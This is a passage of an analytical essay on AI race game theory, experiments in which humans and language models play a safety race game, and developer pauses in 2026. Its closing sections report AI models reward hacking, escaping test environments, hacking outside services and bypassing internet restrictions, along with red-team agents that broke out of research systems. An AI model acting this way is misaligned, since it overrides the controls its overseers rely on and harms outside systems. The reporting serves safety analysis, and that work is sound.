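Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. In the last row, the leader gains 0.1504 during its two safe years. Discounting and the rival's progress reduce the value of everything after that by 45 per cent, so the later race adds 0.55 × 0.3448, or 0.1892. The total of 0.3396 is slightly less than the value of joint racing, so the two safe years don't quite make up for the lost lead.

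If the leader opens by slowing down, it gets 0.370 if the rival paces after catching up and 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing. The leader can't tell in advance whether the rival will pace, because even a follower that intends to pace races until it draws level. On these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17 per cent likely to pace, since it risks about 1.5 per cent of its value for the chance of a 7 per cent gain.

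A leader with a longer lead has less reason to try this. If it were more than about three years ahead, it would do better to keep racing even if it knew that the rival would pace once it caught up, because catching up would take too long. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a longer lead makes pausing easier, since the leader can pause and still win. Here the only gain is the profits from being ahead, and a leader that slows down gives up some of them every day.

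### Slowing down against a rival that never will

Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing for a while even if it is certain its rival will always race. Suppose the effective hazard in the example is 12 per cent a year instead of 9. Racing from the start is then worth 0.3125. Pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.1504 + 0.55 × 0.3125, or about 0.322.

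Slowing down works because the leader alone determines the danger. While the leader stays at the safety threshold and the rival is still behind, nobody has a system that could cause a disaster. This removes the whole hazard for two years, but the leader grows more slowly and its lead shrinks. Once the rival catches up, it can advance the frontier by itself, so slowing down no longer protects anyone.

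A follower never has this option. If it slows down while the leader races, the frontier and the hazard stay the same and the follower earns less. The same is true of a firm tied with a committed racer. The result therefore supports a temporary slowdown by a leader, but not a permanent exit or a slowdown by anyone else.

### Retaliation and the fear of disaster

The strategies in Theorem 1 do not depend on past actions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that let firms punish a past breach. Assuming the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, they find that a grim trigger, which punishes a breach with permanent racing, sustains permanent joint pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together. No other threat would work better, because a firm can always secure the value of joint racing by racing, and the grim trigger already holds it to that value.

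Retaliation isn't the only thing that protects a firm that pauses. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff for the pausing firm in every equilibrium, including those in which firms respond to past behaviour. The argument runs backwards in steps:

1. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing.
2. Suppose one firm pauses for a short time and the other races ahead. The firm in front could now wait for safety to catch up, then pace for a while and race later. Its own plan must be worth at least as much to it as that.
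3. Its plan can be worth that much only if disaster is fairly unlikely. The paused firm benefits from the same low risk, so its payoff can't be too small either.
4. If this minimum is higher than the value of racing, both firms can count on it whenever they are level at the threshold. That makes waiting more valuable at earlier points in the race, which raises the minimum again.

Repeating the steps gives a limit that both firms can rely on. It also limits how likely a disaster can be, because the firms can't both expect large profits if they face a high risk of losing everything.

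The guarantee requires a discount rate greater than α and a *g* above one half, and the worked example's *g* falls just short. Below the upper cutoff, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the minimum can't rise above the value of racing. The argument therefore adds something only when the danger is severe. It also depends on the rival recognising the danger. If the rival thinks its own system is safe, a firm that pauses gets no protection from the rival's caution.

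### How long a breach stays hidden

Developers usually have more capable systems inside the company than on sale. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a system and deploying it, and rivals first see the system at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead if both firms race afterwards.

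When the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, their formula for the value of a secret breakout reduces to

*U* − (*U* − *J*)e^(−*L*/*U*),

where *J* is the value of joint racing and *U* is the value of racing forever without the rival noticing. With no lag, a breakout is worth only *J*. As the lag grows, its value rises towards *U*. In the example, *J* is 0.345 and *U* is 0.417, while joint pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking out becomes profitable when the lag is longer than 0.61 units of time, or about six years. The permissible lag is much shorter at lower hazards.

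| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 10 per cent or more, even a breakout that stayed secret forever wouldn't be worth the risk. Below 5 per cent, even immediate detection wouldn't help, because the firms would rather race together than pace together. Detection matters between these values, where a firm can gain by letting outsiders see its internal progress, because its rival then has less reason to suspect a breakout and race. Joint racing is still an equilibrium at every detection lag, so better detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

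In this version of the model, a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If hidden systems could also escape control, a secret breakout would expose both firms to disaster sooner, so a developer that understood the risk would be less inclined to attempt one.

### When stopping is final

A model of reversible pauses may be a poor guide for a firm that abstains. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, though less as its rival improves. Only advancing the frontier creates danger, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

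Suppose each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational. Then, in every equilibrium, both firms stop by the time the hazard becomes as large as the proportional gain in profit from going on alone. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and will want to stop too.

The firms may not stop until very late. In one of their examples, continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level: 0.3 because its product improves and 0.5 because it takes market share from its rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it matches the profit rate after about 3.5 units of time. In one equilibrium, both firms continue until then, by which time the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78 per cent. If there were no market share to gain, they would stop after one unit of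 time, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. A rival's willingness to stop in reply therefore helps little if neither firm wants to stop first until a disaster has probably already happened.

The problem is worse when firms are slow to learn what their rivals have done. If a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. If they find out sooner, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

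Trust matters as well as speed. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that, if rational, would each stop at once if the other did, and add a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Only high trust makes it very unlikely that two rational firms race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. An abstainer thus needs rivals that will notice its exit quickly and respond to it.

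### How long a lead lasts after a halt

A leader that stops gives its followers nothing new to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that has been keeping pace with the leader through both copying and its own research. If *s* is the share of its progress that came from copying, the leader can halt and stay ahead for

−ln(1 − *s*)/*s*

times its original lead. A six-month lead lasts about eight months if *s* is a half and about twelve if *s* is four fifths. A leader's exit could therefore delay the frontier by longer than the lead itself. Nobody has measured *s*, though. Gan takes the twelve months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works back to a share of about 80 per cent.

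In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent, so the leader achieves nearly as much alone as it would with an agreement. This result assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by blocking it. With that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent, compared with only 79 per cent without it.

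A mutual pause lets both countries hold back for longer than the leader's original lead, but it becomes more fragile the longer it lasts. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would need less and less time to catch up. Gan puts this time at 12 months when the pause begins, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A breach discovered after ten months would therefore be caught in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

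Gan also shows how likely discovery has to be. He gives each country 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for being left behind. A breakout isn't worth attempting if the chance of discovery in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0),

or 32 per cent. That is enough to deter a country that calculates in this way. A country that tried anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

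Deterrence also requires the other country to be willing to resume racing. In this example it is, because its payoff is 1.0 if it resumes and 0.6 if it is left behind. Those payoffs assume a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40 per cent if both do. If the chance when both race rose above 53 per cent, the other country would do better to accept being left behind, and the game would become chicken. So a threat to resume racing stops working if a race between two countries is much more dangerous than one country racing alone. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and he says that no evidence guides the values a country places on survival and control.

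### Where the assumptions matter

**More than two developers.** With two firms, the leader has to predict only one rival's response. The stopping argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, but only if all of them are rational and well informed. If a leader has four rivals that decide independently, and each is 90 per cent likely to follow its example, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent. In the worked example, a 17 per cent chance of a matching response was enough. With the same payoffs, if all four rivals had to match the slowdown, each would need to be about 64 per cent likely to do so.

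*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how fast the hazard grows beyond it. In reality, one developer may put the hazard at 12 per cent a year and another at 3 per cent. The second will race no matter what the first does. If the first is ahead, it can gain some safe time by slowing down, but only until the second catches up.

In the example, safety also improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. If Anthropic is right that important safety research needs frontier models, a pause would slow that research. Lowering *g* from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the cutoffs from 5 to 6 per cent a year and from 10 to 12 per cent a year.

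**These models assume there is no final prize.** Retaliation works in them because a firm that breaks out still has future profits to lose. If the first developer to reach some level of capability could shut the others out for good, a breakout begun close enough to that level would succeed before rivals could respond. The race would then resemble the late rounds of the game Abraham and colleagues describe, and a short detection lag would matter more than it does in the table above.

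Falling behind cannot ruin a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because the firm always earns something and has no debts or fixed costs. A real firm that slows down alone may go bankrupt before its rivals respond. If slowing down alone carries a constant risk of ruin that racing doesn't, the upper cutoff rises by the rate of that risk. The 5 per cent monthly chance of ruin used earlier is equivalent to a rate of about 62 per cent a year, so the cutoff in the example would rise from 10 to 72 per cent. Slowing down against a committed racer would then be worthwhile only if racing carried roughly an even chance of disaster within twelve months.

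## Checking the predictions against experiments

The models of repeated races assume that developers work out how their rivals will respond, but there is little direct evidence on whether people behave that way. Two papers from 2026 report experiments in which people, and then language models, played the same small AI race game. Its rules come from a 2019 model in which companies copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating.

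### A race in which companies copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine a population of 100 companies that race each other in pairs. A safe company needs *W* rounds of development to reach a final prize, *B*. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The two companies also share a smaller income in every round. Each company follows one of three strategies:

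- **Always safe.**
- **Always unsafe.**
- **Conditionally safe**, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

Companies then compare earnings, and one adopts another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns per round and β is how strongly earnings influence the choice. If β is 0.1 and the other company earns 10 units more, the probability is about 73 per cent. A strategy disappears when companies abandon it for one that earns more, so careful strategies can disappear without any company going bankrupt.

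When the prize is near, it is worth far more than the income earned before winning it. Two safe companies get half the prize each, and two unsafe companies get the same shares *s* times as fast if they escape disaster. Both are therefore better off if they are both safe, provided *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5.

Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk than that to spread. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe companies, a safe company gets half the prize from safe rivals and nothing from unsafe ones. An unsafe company gets the whole prize from safe rivals and half from unsafe ones, and gets it sooner. Safety pays better only if

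1/2 > (3/2) × *s* × (1 − *p*),

so *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, all the companies would be better off safe, but the careful ones lose out. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier draft, give an example with a 75 per cent risk in which the always-unsafe strategy makes up 81 per cent of the population in the long run. At a 90 per cent risk it disappears. With five companies in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 per cent.

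Reciprocity doesn't help when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round. A conditionally safe company that copies the rival from then on never catches up.

When the prize is distant, income from the rounds matters more, and a company loses little by being cautious once. With the payoffs Han and colleagues use, the always-safe strategy has the advantage over the always-unsafe one only if the risk of disaster exceeds 64 per cent, while the conditionally safe strategy has it above 25 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is too low, because a conditionally safe company facing an unsafe rival plays unsafe in almost every round, yet the payoff formula leaves out its risk of disaster. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 per cent, so reciprocity would still protect careful companies, but less well.

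### What counts as punishment

An unsafe company in this model can suffer for its behaviour in three ways. It may have a disaster. Someone may detect its unsafe work, in which case it loses that round's income and a safe rival collects all of it. Or a conditionally safe rival may stop being safe, which cuts the unsafe company's income from 2.4 to 2 a round. Punishment here means only that the unsafe strategy earns less, so fewer companies copy it. No company decides to punish another at its own expense.

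Detection works well when the prize is distant. If an unsafe company has a 50 per cent chance of being detected in each round, the always-safe strategy has the advantage whatever the risk of disaster. When the prize is near, detection makes almost no difference, because a round's income is trivial compared with the prize. A developer that counts on bad publicity to restrain a reckless rival is therefore assuming that the rival values its current customers at least as much as the final prize.

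### The game that people played

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned this model into a two-player online game. The experimenters recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent came from South Africa.

Each participant played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, with more for unsafe moves.

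Unsafe moves raised a player's private risk of a setback. The risk equalled a maximum set by the experimenters multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. The maximum was 10 per cent for one group, 60 for another and 90 for the third. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who was unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent risk. At the end, the risk applied only to a player who had won or tied, and if the setback happened, that player lost everything earned in the race. A loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk.

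### What a calculating player would do

Suppose first that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players then each expect the 59 points given earlier, and two unsafe ones 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. A safe player facing an unsafe one never wins and gets 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. The unsafe player in that pair expects

(1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6 × (1 − *p*).

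The three groups were playing different games, because which outcomes are stable depends on the maximum risk, *p*. Mutual safety is stable when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 51.5 per cent. Mutual unsafe play is stable when 68 × (1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which holds for *p* up to about 92.1 per cent.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game |
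|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

A maximum between about 13 and 51.5 per cent would have made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and one above 92.1 per cent would have made it Harmony.

The two stag hunts require very different amounts of trust. With a 60 per cent maximum, a player should be safe only if the other is at least 68 per cent likely to be safe. With a 90 per cent maximum, 3 per cent is enough, because an unsafe player will probably lose everything anyway.

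When players can react to each other, always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move, play safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that single move carries a 10 per cent risk. The rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

The experimenters find that the equilibrium strategies at 10 and 60 per cent begin with an unsafe move and lead to unsafe play throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe, partly because the loser bears no risk. Against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind and keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2, or 16.6 points, whereas an always-unsafe player would tie and expect only 6.8.

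### What people did

People responded to the risk much less than the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the copying model adapted to this game predicts unsafe moves 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. From the second round onwards, people actually made unsafe moves 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a winner who had made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

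The experimenters had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Players' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The copying model fits the results only if it assumes so much random behaviour that earnings have little influence on what players do.

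The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Given the overall average of 58 per cent, this implies that players were unsafe roughly 46 per cent of the time after a safe move and 67 per cent after an unsafe one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the experimenters allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference (p = 0.057).

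The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both players made safe moves, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third in one analysis (p = 0.048) and about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). But players who had just made an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to make another if they were ahead. A simpler analysis that averaged over all situations found no tendency for players to take more risks when they were behind.

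Players could still have a real tendency to take more risks when behind. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so reckless players tend to be in front, which could hide this effect. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which followers race and leaders slow down, would produce that tendency, but this experiment doesn't strongly support it. The experimenters looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating either as cause and effect.

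How rivals respond to a safe move matters most to a developer thinking of holding back. Players answered a safe move with another only slightly more than half the time. They were strangers who couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, so developers that can do both might reciprocate more often.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Several were small, cheap models, but they also included Claude Opus 5. Each model raced against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 per cent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

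The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The figures below show the share of unsafe moves for people and for the five models with published results at each level.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
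| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at low risk and almost never at high risk. It was unsafe in 33 per cent of rounds overall, which suggests that it was also safe at the middle level. Two calculating players would do the same if they trusted each other. But Opus 5 was racing a copy of itself, which tends to make the same choices, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do against a Gemini model or a person.

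Similar averages can be misleading. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's moves, hardly helped to predict the model's. People also varied much more than copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered 87 per cent of the records they compared. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe ones 95 per cent of the time. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns.

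They also tried races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was much higher than in the two-company game, but adding companies also changes the payoffs. By the same calculation as before, mutual safety between players with fixed strategies is stable once the maximum risk reaches 51.5 per cent with two companies, 69 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. The threshold rises because each safe company expects a smaller share of the prize.

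### Delegating the decision to a model

If a company let one of these models set its pace, its choice of model and the instructions it wrote would largely determine that pace. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

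The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Changing the story around the same game raised its share of unsafe moves from zero to as much as a third. Larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves aren't enough to show that they do. Before delegating a decision like this, a company would need to test the model's calculations, reword the problem to see whether the answer changes, and try the model against different opponents.

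### Private risk and shared risk

In both experiments, a disaster strikes only the company that took the risk. That makes holding back alone look better than it would in a race towards a shared catastrophe, because a safe player avoids the disaster even if it loses the race.

Suppose instead that a disaster at the winning company wiped out both players. A safe player facing an unsafe one would expect 5.4 × (1 − *p*), while two unsafe players would each expect 68 × (1 − *p*), assuming that a tie creates only one risk. Being unsafe against an unsafe rival would then be better at any risk below 100 per cent, so the upper threshold of 92.1 per cent would disappear. The lower threshold would stay at 51.5 per cent, because two safe players create no risk. If each unsafe company separately had a chance of destroying both, the upper threshold would again be 92.1 per cent. As in the model from Abraham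 and colleagues, whether to hold back against a rival committed to racing depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

Sharing the risk also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each bear only part of the danger their own speed creates. In an illustrative case, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Competition for the prize explains 65 per cent of the extra risk of catastrophe if the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 25 per cent. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates, an effect that a private-risk experiment leaves out. One company's restraint achieves much less in this model than a common rule.

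Han and colleagues report that sharing the risk makes no difference to their thresholds when the prize is near. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe company that loses such a race gets almost nothing anyway, so it has almost nothing to lose in a disaster. Neither their model nor the game in the two experiments has an outcome worse than losing, so neither can show how developers would behave if they thought a catastrophe would be far worse than a rival's victory. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt someone else, but testing this would require an experiment that gives them such choices.

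### Small stakes and no way out

Each participant got a fixed £2 for finishing and a bonus of up to £5, so even someone who lost everything in the race went home with money. None could go bankrupt, and a bad race didn't affect any later one. The experiment therefore can't show how a firm with lenders to pay, or a state that feared conquest, would behave.

The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people reckless, since every participant had a competitor. Testing this would require a comparison group playing alone with the same payoffs and risks.

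Players also could not leave the race. A safe player still moved forward one step a round and could share the prize, so playing safe was much closer to slowing down than to abstaining. To test abstaining, an experiment would have to let players quit for a fixed payment while their rivals continued, and expose those who quit to any disaster that followed.

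## Checking the estimate against AI developers that held back

People in the laboratory race risked a few pounds, whereas AI developers that hold back risk substantial income. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held something back, but none of them stopped competing, and no frontier developer seems to have left the race outright. Their experience is therefore evidence of what a developer loses by pausing briefly, but much weaker evidence of what it would lose by abstaining.

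### Chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google had its own conversational models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it hadn't fully opened them to the public. It is hard to tell how much of this was restraint, because a chatbot that made things up could also have damaged Google's search business.

Anthropic's case is clearer. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, as it explained a year later in *Core views on AI safety*, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Holding back kept one system off the market for about a year, but it neither stopped OpenAI from releasing a chatbot first nor ruined Anthropic.

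### The pledge Anthropic dropped

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It removed that pledge from the third version of the policy, released on 24 February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME article, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

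The pledge always had an escape clause, though many people had taken it to be unilateral. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So by 2026 the pledge was already a form of conditional restraint.

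Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did without them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can lead to very different results if every company follows them. Companies that copy each other stay as careful as they were at the start, so if they all start with weaker safeguards, they keep them even if all of them would have preferred the safer result.

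Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
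- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards too demanding for one company.** RAND considers its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible", and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview that Futurism quotes that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

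The third reason is the strongest. A company that promises to pause until it meets a standard it can't meet alone has in effect promised to abstain and accept the losses that follow. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that gives up income over ambiguous test results might persuade people even if the results alone don't. GovAI's researchers similarly argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending deployment won't get the same reaction.

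They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant a costly pause. The new one keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public report on risk every three to six months, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

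Mowshowitz argues that breaking a promise harms a company even when the promise was a mistake and the company has a strong reason to break it. It may harm other developers too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, firms that don't trust each other to stop when they should will race until disaster strikes. Anthropic dropped its pledge before ever having to pause under it, which will make it harder for a rival to rely on the next such pledge.

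The original policy did influence other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic says it introduced its own stronger safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is good evidence that developers copy each other's written policies and cheaper precautions. We can't tell from this whether they would copy a pause, which costs far more.

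### What Anthropic paused without a pledge

Within two months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed some of its work anyway. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the reasons. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. By spring, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and some allowed reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the work.

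In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and put those tasks back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Gizmodo points out that the reorganisation began at about the time Anthropic said it wouldn't release its Mythos model to the public because of the cybersecurity risk.

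A second slowdown followed in the summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another a few days later. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks still awaited human review. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI.

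Anthropic has some evidence that fixing the tasks made its models safer. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This was Anthropic's own experiment, and it used a far higher share of flawed tasks than ordinary training would, so it can't show how much danger the April freeze removed. But it suggests that a month spent on quality control can make a developer's own models less dangerous.

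The slowdown also doesn't seem to have done much financial harm. April to June falls within the half-year in which Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. However, missing product features might take longer than that to affect sales.

### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that in July its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The second was early evidence that its next model, Astra, could reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this and explained that a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

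Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models for any research that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post. Research in other areas and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

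OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Their lasting burden may be larger than that of the pause itself. Monitoring the models now takes extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. If half of a developer's research computing needed this monitoring, the extra computing would equal 10 per cent of its research computing every year. Leaving every machine idle for two weeks would waste about 4 per cent of one year's computing. A developer that can spare the computing for monitoring can probably manage a short pause as well.

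### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would not resume training the model involved. The pause applied only to internal development, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies continued as normal, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

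Stopping was harder than deciding to stop. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes. When the run failed to stop automatically in September, people were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

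OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts its 11 days from the day of the incident. The wider pause began later and was in force by 25 September, so it lasted between six and eleven days.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet. OpenAI then closed the routes they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, so the repair also protected people outside the company. This supports the idea that time spent testing a finished system can be worth more than the same delay earlier. But the testing didn't make OpenAI's systems secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security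 overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

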